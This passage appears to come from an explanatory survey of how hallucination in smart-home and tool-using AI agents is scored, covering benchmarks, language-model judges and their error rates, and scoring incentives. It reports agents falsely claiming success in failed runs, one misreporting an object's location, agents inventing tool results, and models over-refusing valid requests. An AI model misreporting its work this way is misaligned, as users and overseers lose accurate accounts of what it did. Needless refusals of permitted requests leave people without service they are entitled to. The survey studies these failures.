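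No category covers non-existent or wrong devices. An agent that turned on the study fan instead of the bedroom fan would presumably fall under "required change missing", together with agents that did nothing. The counts come from failed tasks, so they also leave out every invalid call that an agent recovered from.

### Larger homes

Half of the tasks take place in small homes with an average of 5.5 devices, and 30 percent in medium homes with an average of 35. The remaining 220 tasks all use one large home with 31 rooms and 135 devices. Every model did worse in the large home than in the small ones.

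Gemini 3.1 Pro's score drops by about 12 points, but the paper is inconsistent about the starting score. When the prompt describes the whole home, the score falls from 95.3 to 83.8 percent in the text and from 88.9 to 76.8 percent in the detailed results. The table uses the detailed results, with the small-home score first in each pair.

| Model | All tasks | Commands to a single device | Commands to several devices |
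|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.9 / 76.8 | 96.0 / 93.3 | 94.4 / 66.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 85.6 / 74.5 | 92.0 / 86.7 | 90.4 / 66.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 82.2 / 68.6 | 90.7 / 90.0 | 86.4 / 58.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 79.8 / 53.6 | 85.3 / 76.7 | 81.6 / 32.0 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 59.8 / 33.6 | 82.7 / 60.0 | 52.8 / 14.0 |

The results don't show that the strongest models lose track of which devices exist as the device list grows. Gemini 3.1 Pro carried out 72 of 75 single-device commands in the small homes and 28 of 30 in the large one, a difference that could easily be chance.

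Most of the drop comes from commands to several devices, such as setting every light above 80 percent brightness to 40 percent. In a home with 135 devices, many more lights may meet that condition, and missing one fails the task. Long requests in HomeBench are hard for the same reason. A small model like Qwen3.5-9B also seems to have trouble finding a single device in a long list, but the large-home score here comes from 30 tasks in one home, which may have oddities such as confusingly similar room names.

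### A robot and networked devices together

*HomeLoop* (ElMallah, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests an agent that controls a simulated robot and can also use the home's cameras, sensors and connected appliances. Most benchmarks test robot agents and smart-home agents separately. Each of the 20 tasks begins with an ambiguous alert or message. A smoke alarm, for example, may mean a pan about to catch fire, a pan already burning, a resident cooking or a faulty sensor.

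Every task has a list of checks, and the agent must satisfy all of them. Some apply to the final state, such as "the stove is off". Others are "always" or "never" rules that apply throughout the run. While a resident is cooking, for example, the stove must stay on, so an agent that turns it off and then on again fails. Comparing the home before and after the run would not reveal this failure. Each action also uses units from a budget, from one for reading a sensor to 42 for messaging the emergency services, and the run ends if the agent exceeds the budget.

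GPT-6 Astra scored highest of the six models, with 61.9 percent when each family of tasks had equal weight. Across all models, 122 of 240 runs failed. In 42 of the failed runs, the agent did something the task forbade, such as shutting off the water because of a spilled watering can, and in 16 it left out a necessary intervention.

ElMallah and colleagues don't count ungrounded actions, meaning actions with no basis in what the agent has observed. Calling a skill that doesn't exist affects the result only if it is one of three unusable replies or calls in a row, which end the run. The design also prevents some fabrications. To pick something up, the robot has to refer to an object the software has detected in an image from the robot's camera, so it can't reach for a cup it has merely assumed is there.

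Agents sometimes acted before looking. After a smoke alarm, Astra switched off the stove within 0.6 seconds of simulated time, before taking any image, both when a pan was on fire and when a resident was cooking. It passed the first task and failed the second, although it had the same evidence in both. Turning off a stove when the smoke alarm sounds is a defensible precaution, but passing the first task doesn't show that Astra knew there was a fire. Some tasks require the agent to photograph the cause, but a photo taken after the agent intervenes also meets that requirement.

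HomeLoop's checks on messages are similarly loose, because they cover who receives a message but not whether it is true. In two of the homes used for a further test, the model Gemma 4 31B put a mug on the dining table and reported that it was on the coffee table. The model failed because the mug was in the wrong place, and the false report did not affect the score.

### Mistakes that leave no trace

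The problem is worst for impossible requests. If the agent tries to turn on the missing oven, the simulator rejects the command and the home stays as it should. A check of the final state would pass the agent even if it then told the resident that the oven was heating up. Vaghasiya, Bhat and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, warn about this kind of false pass, in which an unchanged state counts as success. They compared the scores of four general tool-use benchmarks with expert judgments and found that the two disagreed on 92 of 496 tasks.

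When a task fails, the final state also doesn't show whether the agent admitted it. *DevicesWorld* (Li, Geng and colleagues, 2026) tested five agents on tasks spread across phones, computers and a simulated home. The agent declared the task complete in 58.3 percent of failed runs and ran out of steps or time in the rest. An agent that knowingly gave up would presumably be counted as declaring the task complete. The figure is therefore an upper limit on false claims of success, but it suggests that they are common.

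The timing of the check can also affect the score. GPT-4.1 did unexpectedly badly on SimuHome's feasible complaints partly because it made lights fade in over two or three seconds, while the simulator measured the brightness immediately. With a three-second delay before the check, its success rate rose from 44 to 62 percent.

Keeping separate records would solve much of this. Vaghasiya and colleagues' own benchmark records whether an agent succeeded at the first attempt or only after an error. *OmniSmartHome*, which runs on SimuHome's simulator, requires the agent to declare which device it believes the user means before it can finish. If that device is missing, the correct declaration is "no target". The benchmark scores the declaration separately from the outcome, which distinguishes an agent that chose the right device but set it wrongly from one that chose the wrong device.

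Other researchers examine the steps themselves. *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (2026) looks for agents that report a tool's results without having run any tool. *Beyond the Final Answer* (2025) uses a language model to compare each of the agent's thoughts with the tool results it had received by then.

Counting attempted calls to non-existent devices would be simpler and wouldn't require a language model. SimuHome already keeps a history of each agent's calls to check that the agent looked up the right room, so a program could compare the device in every call with the list of devices in the home.

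## Scoring by a language-model judge

Checking the device registry and the home's final state won't catch every hallucinated action. Suppose the agent in the invented household asks which room to light, gets no reply, and acts on an answer it made up. Or suppose its command to the bedroom lamp has no effect, and it carries on as if the lamp were on. In either case, its next command may be `kitchen.light.turn_on()`, which names a real device and a real function. Finding the mistake requires comparing the command with everything the agent had seen before issuing it.

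To detect a false report, a program can read that the lamp is off, but it also has to recognise that the agent's statement "You're all set for bed" implied the lamp was on. Some benchmarks therefore use a second language model, called a judge, to score what the agent did. The measured hallucination rate then reflects the judge's mistakes as well as the agent's.

### Frozen snapshots

Zhang and colleagues use a language-model judge for every score in MIRAGE-Bench, which tests agents on websites, office software and computer code, not in homes. They started from six existing benchmarks, including TheAgentCompany, a simulated software firm, and WorkArena, which has tasks in business software. Hallucinations in such environments are hard to reproduce, because a small difference early on can completely change the rest of the run.

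To solve this, the researchers froze the run at a step where the agent was likely to hallucinate but already had enough information not to. They saved the agent's whole input at that step: the instructions, the history and the current screen. Each tested model received this snapshot and wrote only the next thought and action. The researchers used o4-mini, an OpenAI model, to produce variations of some snapshots.

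The snapshots cover six risk settings, one of which has two versions. The table shows hallucination rates in percent for three of the 13 models, all from 2025 or earlier.

| Risk setting | What the agent faces | GPT-4o | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Out-of-scope query | A coworker asks something the agent has no information about | 32.3 | 37.1 | 49.6 |
| Unexpected transition | The last action had no effect | 38.5 | 20.5 | 55.1 |
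| Unachievable goal | Something the task requires does not exist or is off limits | 59.3 | 45.7 | 55.7 |
| Ill-specified instruction | The instructions are incomplete or misleading | 34.8 | 20.3 | 49.3 |
| Flawed history, repetitive | The agent has been repeating an action | 34.5 | 32.5 | 35.1 |
| Flawed history, erroneous | Feedback shows that an earlier action was wrong | 31.1 | 18.5 | 37.7 |
| Pop-up | An advertisement or update notice appears | 0.0 | 15.0 | 0.0 |
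| All | | 33.9 | 29.0 | 41.6 |

Unachievable goals are the closest to a request to use an oven that the home doesn't have. In one WorkArena task, an agent running on GPT-4o had to sort a list by "Company eye", a nonexistent column whose name was made of random words. The agent selected "Company" instead. This is a wrong-entity error, like setting the study dehumidifier.

Zhang and colleagues created unexpected transitions by replacing the screen that should have followed an action with the one before it, so a click that should have opened a new conversation appeared to do nothing. For out-of-scope queries, o4-mini wrote replies in which a coworker answers the agent's question with another question. The idea came from a real run in which a simulated manager asked how long some code repositories would be offline. The agent replied "1-2 weeks", although nothing in its input supported this.

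### Three scores and two metrics

The judge, also o4-mini, gives each response a score of 2 (faithful), 1 (incomplete) or 0 (hallucinated). An action is incomplete if it leaves the outcome open. For example, an agent that scrolls down to look for the missing column may then report the problem or click on something else, but the snapshot ends before either happens.

- Utility score = sum of the utilities of all responses ÷ number of snapshots
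- Hallucination rate = responses scored 0 ÷ number of snapshots

The published utility scores run from 0 to 1, so a faithful action counts as 1, an incomplete one as 0.5 and a hallucinated one as 0. The share of each kind of action can be calculated from the utility score and the hallucination rate. GPT-4o's utility score was 0.569 and its hallucination rate 0.339, so about 48 percent of its actions were faithful and 18 percent incomplete. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the shares were 46 and 25 percent. Claude hallucinated less often than GPT-4o only because more of its actions were incomplete.

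When goals were unachievable, only about 8 percent of GPT-4o's actions were faithful, even though the agents always had some way to report the problem. Another 33 percent were incomplete, and some of those might have become hallucinations a step later.

### What the judge is given

A judge ought to compare the action with everything the agent had seen, but the published prompts give it much less. They contain a description of the trap, the agent's thinking, its action and usually a short extract from the snapshot. For an unexpected transition, the prompt states that the previous action had no effect. Describing the trap makes the judge's task easier, but the same prompt would not work on an ordinary run, where nobody has marked the traps.

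For unachievable goals, the extract is the task itself, and the prompt states that part of the task is impossible but doesn't specify which part. The judge can probably guess that "Company eye" isn't a real column. But if the task were to turn on the kitchen light and the kitchen oven, the judge would have no way of knowing which one was missing.

The score also depends on what the agent writes about its reasons. An agent that retries a failed click gets a 2 if its thinking mentions the failure and a 1 if it doesn't, even though the action is the same.

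Zhang and colleagues class some behaviour as hallucinated even though it involves no obvious fabrication. In one example, an agent repeatedly failed to send a file through a chat program, then told the user it had failed and asked them to send the file. Zhang and colleagues object that the agent gave up too early. They may be right, but the agent was honest about the failure.

*Fabrication After Tool Failure* shows how a judge can err when it lacks information. Its judge had to decide whether an agent's reason for refusing to answer was true. When a question fell outside what the tool could do, the judge labelled truthful refusals as false. A human reviewer checked a sample that included ten of these labels and confirmed none of them. The researchers excluded all 336 questions outside the tool's scope from their main analysis.

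### Agreement with people

Zhang and colleagues compared their judge with human labels on 160 responses, spread roughly evenly over the three scores. Scores from o4-mini matched the human labels in 75.6 percent of all cases and 78.9 percent of the hallucinated ones. Scores from Claude 3.5 Sonnet matched more often, in 76.9 percent of all cases and 89.5 percent of the hallucinated ones.

o4-mini did not always agree with itself either. When Zhang and colleagues ran it again with some randomness in its output, it repeated its original score 84.9 percent of the time in one run and 81.9 percent in another. Rearranging the sections of the prompt changed 12.5 percent of the scores in one version and 22.5 percent in another. The second figure is nearly as high as the 24.4 percent of cases in which o4-mini disagreed with people.

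A judge's mistakes can push the measured rate in either direction. Missed hallucinations lower it, while false alarms raise it. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) gives the standard relationship, which in plainer notation is:

m = s × t + f × (1 − t)

Here m is the measured rate and t the true one. The judge's sensitivity, s, is the share of real hallucinations that it flags, and f is the share of other actions that it wrongly flags. Solving for t gives the correction that *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends:

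t = (m − f) ÷ (s − f)

For MIRAGE-Bench, s is presumably 78.9 percent. Zhang and colleagues don't report f, but their other figures limit its range. An accuracy of 75.6 percent means that o4-mini scored 39 of 160 responses wrongly. If a third of the responses (about 53) were hallucinated, it missed about 11 of them and made the other 28 mistakes among the remaining 107. Anywhere from none to all of those 28 could be false alarms, and the rest would be confusions between faithful and incomplete responses, which don't affect the hallucination rate. The false-alarm rate could therefore be anything from 0 to about 26 percent.

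| False-alarm rate | GPT-4o, corrected | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, corrected | Qwen2.5-7B, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 43.0% | 36.8% | 52.7% |
| 10% | 34.7% | 27.6% | 45.9% |
| 20% | 23.6% | 15.3% | 36.7% |
| 26% | 14.9% | 5.7% | 29.5% |

GPT-4o's true rate on these snapshots could be as low as 15 percent or as high as 43 percent, even before allowing for the small sample. The ranking of the models is more reliable, because it stays the same as long as the judge makes each kind of mistake equally often for every model. The judge's error rates may differ between models if one model's explanations are more persuasive than another's.

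Zhang and colleagues describe the 78.9 percent as accuracy on responses "with a utility score of zero", but don't specify whether the human or the judge assigned the zeros. If the judge did, the figure measures what share of its zeros were correct, and its sensitivity is also unknown.

### An easier judging task

*SMH-Bench* reports 98 percent agreement between its judge, GPT-5, and human experts on 200 randomly chosen samples. The smart-home simulator checks anything that changes a device, so GPT-5 only has to judge answers to questions about the home and whether requests for clarification were appropriate. For a question such as which lights are on, GPT-5 can check the reply against a stored answer without having to infer what the agent believed or overlooked.

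Agreement also depends on which samples are judged. The best models answered roughly 90 percent of SMH-Bench's questions about the home correctly, so a judge that approved every answer to those questions would agree with the experts about 90 percent of the time. In MIRAGE-Bench's evenly spread sample, a judge that always gave the same score would be right only a third of the time. The 98 percent agreement is still a good result, but it doesn't show that GPT-5 could reliably detect an invented reply from a resident.

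### Judging whole runs

In benchmarks from 2026, judges examine an agent's entire run, with no marked trap. *Beyond Final Answers* applies this method to 225 runs by agents that monitor industrial equipment. In one run, the agent had to look for anomalies in a chiller's water flow. The detection tool returned an empty result, but the agent reported finding anomalies. A lookup would have missed this error because the chiller, the sensor and the tool all existed.

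A human reviewer and a language-model judge labelled each run. For the 224 runs with complete labels, the results were:

| | Human found a hallucination | Human found none |
|---|---|---|
| Judge found a hallucination | 141 | 36 |
| Judge found none | 12 | 35 |

These counts provide the figure that MIRAGE-Bench lacks. The judge flagged 92 percent of the hallucinated runs, but also 51 percent of the clean ones. The overall rates, 68.3 percent from the human reviewers and 79.1 percent from the judge, look fairly close only because most of the runs were hallucinated. With the same error rates, this judge would report a hallucination rate of 55 percent for an agent that hallucinated in 10 percent of its runs, and 51 percent for an agent that never did.

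The formula can correct for this, but not precisely. According to *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026), the correction becomes unstable when s − f is small. Here s − f is 0.41, so the correction more than doubles any error in the measured rate. The false-alarm rate is also uncertain by about 12 percentage points either way, because it comes from only 71 clean runs. If the judge flagged 79 percent of a new batch of runs, the true rate could plausibly be from 56 to 75 percent.

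The judge did worst on references to things absent from the run's history, a type of hallucination that a registry can't catch. The human reviewer found this fault in 17 runs, and the judge identified it in three of them. The judge's prompt may be part of the reason. The paper defines this type as referring to an entity or result that is absent from earlier steps, but the prompt describes it as referring to things "that do not exist". An invented reading from a real sensor fits the paper's definition better than the prompt's.

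The human labels may also be biased. The paper describes the review as blind, but the reviewers' files included the judge's verdict, which they were told to ignore at first. Some reviewers may have looked at it early, which would inflate their agreement with the judge.

Liu and colleagues set judges a harder task in AgentHallu, which has 693 runs from seven agent frameworks. The judge must decide whether a run is hallucinated, meaning that its final answer is plausible but wrong, and then find the step responsible. GPT-5 did best on the first part, with 70.6 percent accuracy, compared with the 63.9 percent that labelling every run as hallucinated would have scored.

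With the standard prompt, Gemini 2.5 Pro found the right step most often, in 41.1 percent of hallucinated runs. For errors in tool use, which are the most relevant to smart homes, the best result was Claude 4.5 Sonnet's 19.4 percent. The 11.6 percent in the abstract is the average of five commercial models. Long runs were harder. GPT-5 found the step in 40.3 percent of runs with up to five steps, but in 23.9 percent of those with 11 or more. Showing GPT-5 the run one step at a time raised its overall result from 32.7 to 42.7 percent, but more than tripled the text it had to process.

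Human annotators initially agreed on whether a run was hallucinated in 98.9 percent of cases, and on the step in 77.9 percent. Comparing these figures with the judges' scores is unfair because the humans had the correct answers and the judges did not. Liu and colleagues also removed every run on which four models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, agreed completely, so the judges would presumably do better on an unfiltered set. Because of this filtering, the share of runs in the dataset that are hallucinated, 64 percent, does not measure how often agents hallucinate.

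### Confident reports of success

Judges are particularly unreliable when an agent falsely reports success. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, examined 9,876 customer-service runs by agents from eight model families. A program had already checked whether each run left the database in the right state. In 616 of the 1,730 failed runs, the agent claimed in its last message that it had done what the customer wanted.

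Advani then asked five models to tell these false successes from real ones, using several different prompts. Advani measured their performance by AUROC, the chance that a judge rates a random false success as more suspicious than a random real one, so guessing scores 0.5. No judge scored above 0.65, even with the full task specification. The judges tended to give confident wording higher scores. On average, they rated failed runs as more complete when the runs ended with a claim of success than when they ended with an admission of failure.

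People can make the same mistake. In an example from *GAUGE* (2026), a customer wanted to change all pending T-shirt orders, and the agent reported that both modifications were complete. A human panel gave the conversation an average satisfaction rating of 5.5 out of 7, but one of the orders had not changed.

A smart home has an advantage here because a program can read the lamp's state. A language model could extract the claim from the agent's message ("the bedroom lamp is on"), and the program could check it. The judge would then only interpret a sentence, which is closer to what GPT-5 does in SMH-Bench. This would not help with claims the home has no record of, such as what a resident said.

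### When only risky moments count

The 616 false successes that Advani reports are 36 percent of the failed runs but 6 percent of all runs. The rates in MIRAGE-Bench come from an even narrower set of cases, because Zhang and colleagues tested agents only at moments selected as likely to provoke a hallucination.

Suppose one in 50 of an agent's steps is risky, and the agent hallucinates in 33.9 percent of risky steps and never in others. It would hallucinate in about 0.7 percent of all steps. If its runs were 20 steps long and risky steps occurred independently, about 13 percent of runs would contain at least one hallucination. A benchmark that labels whole runs, like *Beyond Final Answers*, will therefore tend to report a higher rate than one that counts every step, even if the agents are equally good.

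The rate also depends on the mix of risky moments. GPT-4o's 33.9 percent combines 0 percent for pop-ups with 59.3 percent for unachievable goals, so adding more pop-ups would make it look more reliable. The mix also matters in *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, in which the tool always fails. With a typical prompt, 14.1 percent of the model's answers were dishonest, averaged over eight equally common types of failure. The rates ranged from zero for timeouts and server errors to 45.3 percent when the tool reported success but had blanked out the value.

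## How one set of answers yields different hallucination rates

The agent in the invented household has a hallucination rate of 17, 25, 33 or 75 percent, depending on the scoring rule. It correctly turned on the kitchen light (A) and refused the request about the garage heater (E), but it wrongly refused to turn on the bedroom lamp (B). It also sent three bad commands. One was to a kitchen oven the household doesn't have (C), one was to the study dehumidifier when the request was for one in a nonexistent store room (D), and one was to set the speed of a fan that only turns on and off (F).

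| Measure | What counts | Out of | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failure on invalid requests, as in HomeBench | C, D, F | C, D, E, F | 3/4 = 75% |
| Answers naming an absent device | C | All six answers | 1/6 = 17% |
| Answers with a fabricated device or function | C, F | All six answers | 2/6 = 33% |
| CHAIR for devices | Oven | Light, oven, dehumidifier, fan | 1/4 = 25% |
| POPE for absent devices | Oven | Oven, store-room dehumidifier, garage heater | 1/3 = 33% |
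| Unwanted changes to the home | D | All six answers | 1/6 = 17% |
| False rejections | B | A, B | 1/2 = 50% |

CHAIR is the share of the devices an agent mentions that don't exist, and POPE is the share of a checklist's absent devices that the agent mentions. The table assumes that both refusals contain only `error_input`, and therefore mention no device, and that the study dehumidifier wasn't already at 0.

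Two measures give a hallucination rate of 17 percent, but one counts the oven command and the other counts the dehumidifier command. A verifier that checked commands against the device registry would reduce only the first rate to zero.

The hallucination rate also depends on whether the tester counts wrong-entity errors. Counting the dehumidifier error as well as the fabricated device and function raises the rate per answer from 33 to 50 percent.

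### Units and denominators

Each of the household's requests involves one operation, so the rate per request equals the rate per operation. This changes if the resident combines requests. If the resident had sent the same six requests in three messages of two, the three bad commands would fall in either two or all three messages. The rate per message would then be 67 or 100 percent, depending only on how the requests were paired.

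An agent that uses tools also takes steps before it answers. If it looked up two things before each answer, it would take 18 steps in all, and the three bad commands would make up 17 percent of them.

*Object Hallucination in Image Captioning* (2018) introduced two versions of CHAIR, one that divides by the number of objects mentioned and one that divides by the number of sentences. Chakraborty and colleagues use the per-object version. For the household, a per-answer version would give a rate of 17 percent instead of 25.

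The POPE rate depends on which devices are on the checklist. The household's list has the three absent devices the resident asked for. Adding ten devices that nobody mentioned, such as a toaster, would reduce the rate from 33 to 8 percent without any change in the agent's answers.

Question-answering tests use other denominators. *When Should LLMs Abstain?* (2026) divides wrong answers by all questions to get its hallucination rate, and also reports wrong answers as a share of the questions the model attempted. *MedMemoryBench* (2026), a test of memory systems for healthcare, counts wrongful refusals as wrong answers, and its hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers that are not refusals.

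The next table applies these denominators to the three bad commands. The last column shows what each rate would be if the agent improved by turning on the bedroom lamp instead of refusing.

| Bad commands as a share of | Original answers | With the lamp turned on |
|---|---|---|
| All requests | 3/6 = 50% | 3/6 = 50% |
| Invalid requests | 3/4 = 75% | 3/4 = 75% |
| Commands sent | 3/4 = 75% | 3/5 = 60% |
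| Wrong answers | 3/4 = 75% | 3/3 = 100% |

Three of the denominators happen to give 75 percent for the original answers. Correcting the answer about the lamp leaves one of these rates unchanged, lowers another and raises the third to 100 percent. A rate that divides by wrong answers measures the share of an agent's mistakes that are hallucinations, so it can rise when the agent makes fewer mistakes.

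### Incomplete and badly formatted answers

HomeBench accepts only `error_input` as a refusal. If the agent had answered the garage request with "There is no heater in the garage", its failure rate on invalid requests would have risen from 75 to 100 percent.

Applied literally to the whole reply, Chakraborty and colleagues' definition would also raise CHAIR from 25 to 40 percent and POPE from 33 to 67 percent, because it would count the garage heater as hallucinated. Yet they praise a model for a similar reply, in which it declined to turn on a light that wasn't in the scene. A tester can avoid this problem by counting only the devices the agent tries to use.

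Some answers are too garbled for a program to read. If the fan command had lacked its closing bracket, a tester could still count it as a fabricated function (2 of 6, or 33 percent), drop it (1 of 5, or 20 percent), or report it separately as unreadable (1 of 6, or 17 percent, with another 17 percent unreadable). *When Should LLMs Abstain?* lists unreadable answers separately, which seems the best option because readers can then work out the other two rates.

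### The share of invalid requests

About 40 percent of HomeBench's test requests are wholly invalid. A resident who knows the home will probably make such requests far less often. The next table assumes, for illustration, that they make up 2 percent of requests and that all others are valid. It keeps each agent's error rates for valid and invalid requests fixed. In Li and colleagues' tests of single-device requests with worked examples, GPT-4o wrongly rejected 13.0 percent of valid requests and failed on 12.9 percent of invalid ones, and the table uses these rates.

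| Share of all requests | 40% invalid | 2% invalid (assumed) |
|---|---|---|
| Household agent acts on an invalid request | 30.0% | 1.5% |
| Household agent refuses a valid request | 30.0% | 49.0% |
| GPT-4o acts on an invalid request | 5.2% | 0.3% |
| GPT-4o refuses a valid request | 7.8% | 12.8% |

The share of refusals that are correct also depends on how many requests are invalid. If 40 percent of requests are invalid, about 82 percent of GPT-4o's refusals would be correct. If 2 percent are invalid, only about 12 percent of its refusals would be correct, so a message telling a resident that a device doesn't exist would usually be wrong.

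The share of invalid requests can change which system scores higher overall. Jin and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-7B once with worked examples alone and once inside their agent framework, which checks requests before acting. The framework raised success on invalid single-device requests from 14.1 to 87.0 percent but lowered it on valid ones from 67.0 to 50.4 percent.

| Combined success rate | 40% invalid | 2% invalid (assumed) |
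|---|---|---|
| Model with worked examples | 45.8% | 65.9% |
| Model inside the framework | 65.1% | 51.1% |

If all errors are equally bad, the model does equally well with and without the framework when 18.5 percent of requests are invalid. Below that percentage, it does better without the framework.

Keeping the error rates fixed is a simplification, because the requests residents make may be harder or easier for an agent than HomeBench's. For example, residents may rarely ask for an oven they never owned but sometimes ask for a heater they have just moved to another room.

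### Why the rate needs a false-rejection rate beside it

An agent that refuses everything is useless, but it would score zero on every hallucination measure in the first table. More realistic agents can also reduce their hallucination rate by answering less.

In *KGHaluBench* (2026), a test of factual knowledge, two small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B, each matched the reference description in 38.8 percent of responses. But Llama hallucinated in 30.0 percent of its responses and Gemma in 58.7 percent. The difference arose because Llama abstained about 31 percent of the time and Gemma less than 3 percent. Among the questions each model answered, the hallucination rates were closer, at about 44 percent for Llama and 60 percent for Gemma.

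Llama is arguably still the better model, since it made fewer false statements for the same number of right ones. But in a home, the value of a refusal depends on whether the request was possible, so a test needs both possible and impossible requests. *Hallucination as output-boundary misclassification* (2026) defines hallucination as answering when the model should have abstained. Its combined method for making models abstain reduced the hallucination rate to between 0 and 4 percent, but GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini also abstained on 10 percent of the questions they could have answered. One of its tests couldn't detect this problem, because all 100 items call for abstention.

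*AgentAbstain* (2026) uses paired tasks and jointly scores the decisions to act and to abstain. Suppose a test of the household paired the kitchen light with the missing kitchen oven, and the bedroom lamp with the missing garage heater. The agent acted on both requests in the first pair and refused both in the second. It got two of the four requests right, but it didn't respond differently to the existing and missing devices in either pair.

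On a second benchmark of 50 tasks, Jin and colleagues report separate success rates for clear requests, where an unnecessary question counts against the agent, and ambiguous ones, where the agent has to ask.

### Does right-or-wrong scoring reward guessing?

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that common tests encourage models to make things up. Most tests give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with probability p of being right therefore earns p points on average, which is better than abstaining even when p is 1 percent. Developers choose and improve models using such scores, so the models learn to guess. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined gave no credit for admitting uncertainty.

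They propose taking away L points for a wrong answer and telling the model so in advance. A guess is then worth p − (1 − p) × L on average, which is more than zero only if:

p > L ÷ (1 + L)

With a penalty of 1, the model should answer if its confidence is above 50 percent. The threshold rises to 75 percent with a penalty of 3 and to 90 percent with a penalty of 9.

In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) tested a simple safeguard under different scoring rules. The model answered each of 4,326 factual questions twice and abstained if its two answers disagreed. The safeguard reduced false answers, but a developer who looked only at accuracy would have rejected it. With ordinary questions, it lowered the accuracy of all four models tested, including Gemini 3 Pro, which fell from 71 to 61 percent. When the prompt stated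 a rule equivalent to an error penalty of 1, the safeguard raised Gemini's average score from 0.46 to 0.55.

This supports the claim that accuracy scores discourage safeguards, but it doesn't show how much hallucination in current models comes from such scores. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) points out that the 2025 paper names both a lack of knowledge and the incentive to guess as causes, but doesn't separate them experimentally. Some evidence suggests that incentives in training matter. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) rewarded models for saying "I don't know" during training, and changing the size of the reward shifted the balance between right and wrong answers.

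HomeBench only partly fits the argument, because it gives full credit for `error_input` when a request is impossible. Suppose an agent assigns probability q to a request being valid, and would write the right command for a valid request 80 percent of the time. Issuing a command then scores 0.8 × q points on average, and refusing scores 1 − q, so refusing scores higher when q is below about 56 percent.

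But an agent that outputs `error_input` is in effect claiming that a room, device or function is missing, not admitting uncertainty. On an impossible request, that claim is the right answer. The equivalent of "I don't know" would be to ask a question such as "Do you mean the dehumidifier in the study?", which HomeBench never credits. If q is 50 percent, a command earns 0.4 points on average, a refusal 0.5 and a question nothing. The argument therefore holds for questions. An unsure agent scores higher on average by guessing than by asking, although its best guess may be that the device doesn't exist.

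The best guess also depends on the mix of requests. An agent that learned nothing from the device list would do best on HomeBench's single-device requests by refusing them all, because 52 percent are invalid. In a home where 2 percent of requests were invalid, it would usually do better to try the command. Training an agent to maximise its HomeBench score could therefore make it refuse too often in a real home.

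Most of the models that Li and colleagues tested rarely refused with the bare prompt. HomeBench's scoring can't explain this, since those models hadn't trained on the benchmark. They may have learned from other tests to guess, or some may have misunderstood the required answer.

Other scoring rules give partial credit for abstaining. *AA-Omniscience* (2025), a knowledge test, adds a point for a right answer, subtracts one for a wrong answer and gives zero for abstaining, so answering raises the expected score only if the answer is more than 50 percent likely to be right. In MIRAGE-Bench, Zhang and colleagues set the same threshold on a different scale by giving half credit for incomplete actions. Under the AA-Omniscience rule, the household agent would score −17 out of a possible 100 if its correct refusal of the garage heater earned a point, or −33 if all refusals earned zero. An agent that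 refused everything would score 67 or 0, so even with a penalty for errors, evaluators still have to decide what a refusal is worth.

### Weighting errors by their cost

All of these rules treat every wrong command as equally bad. *Designing for Doubt* (2026) cites an extreme case from tests of web agents, in which an agent that abstains and one that leaks a user's credit card both score zero.

A cost-weighted score is a sum of errors in which each error is weighted by how serious it is. Suppose two agents each handle 1,000 requests in a home with door locks. The weights below are invented, and turning on the wrong lamp has a weight of 1.

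| Error | Cost of each | Agent 1 | Agent 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turns on the wrong lamp | 1 | 20 | 5 |
| Refuses a valid request | 1 | 40 | 30 |
| Unlocks the wrong door | 50 | 0 | 1 |
| **Total errors** | | 60 | 36 |
| **Total cost** | | 60 | 85 |

Agent 2 makes fewer wrong-entity errors (6 versus 20) and fewer false rejections, but its total cost is higher because it unlocked a door.

The penalty for a wrong command also affects when an agent should act. If a correct command is worth one point, the formula above gives a confidence threshold of 50 percent for the lamp and 98 percent for the lock. An agent that is 90 percent sure what the resident meant should therefore turn on the lamp but ask before unlocking the door.

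Rare errors dominate the total, which makes it hard to measure. Agent 1 unlocked no wrong doors in 1,000 requests, but this result is compatible with a true rate of up to about 3.7 per 1,000, which would add 184 to its expected cost. A benchmark would need many requests involving locks to measure this rate properly.

The more common objection is that the penalties are arbitrary. Nothing in the example justifies 50 rather than 10, and a wrongly unlocked door matters more in some homes than in others. Kalai and colleagues consider penalties based on real harm impractical because the harm depends on the problem, the application and the users. *CASEL* (2026), which simulates agents whose actions differ in their consequences, relies on assumed constants and cost weights in a fixed ratio. Different assumptions could favour a different system.

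However, an unweighted error rate also uses weights. It gives every error the same weight, so wrongly unlocking a door counts as no worse than wrongly turning on a lamp, which few residents would accept. A tester can also report how much the result depends on the weights. In the example, Agent 1 scores better whenever wrongly unlocking a door is more than 25 times as bad as wrongly turning on a lamp. Readers can judge whether that is true for their own homes without agreeing on an exact weight.

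The ranking of errors by severity need not be arbitrary either. *Beyond Attack-Success Rate* (2026) grades the actions of agents under attack by whether someone can reverse the effect, whether it reaches other people or shared property, and whether it gives anyone new access. The same criteria work for mistakes made without an attack. The lamp and the lock are both easy to switch back, so reversibility alone would rank them equally, but an unlocked door lets people in. The criteria only rank errors and can't establish that the lock error is 50 times as serious as the lamp error. A benchmark could still report the number of errors at each level and let readers choose the weights.

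## Comparing agent frameworks

A model's hallucination rate also depends on its agent framework, the software that supplies its prompt and tools and may check its commands before they run. Jin and colleagues compare three ways of running one small model, Qwen2.5-7B, on HomeBench, and find that success on impossible single-device requests ranges from 14 to 87 percent. Most of the difference probably comes from a program that corrects the commands after the model writes them, so the higher score doesn't show that the model invents fewer devices.

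### Plain prompting, SAGE and DS-IA

With plain prompting, the model reads HomeBench's prompt and four worked examples, then answers once.

SAGE works in a loop of reasoning and tool calls, like the agents in SimuHome. One of its tools lets it ask the resident a question.

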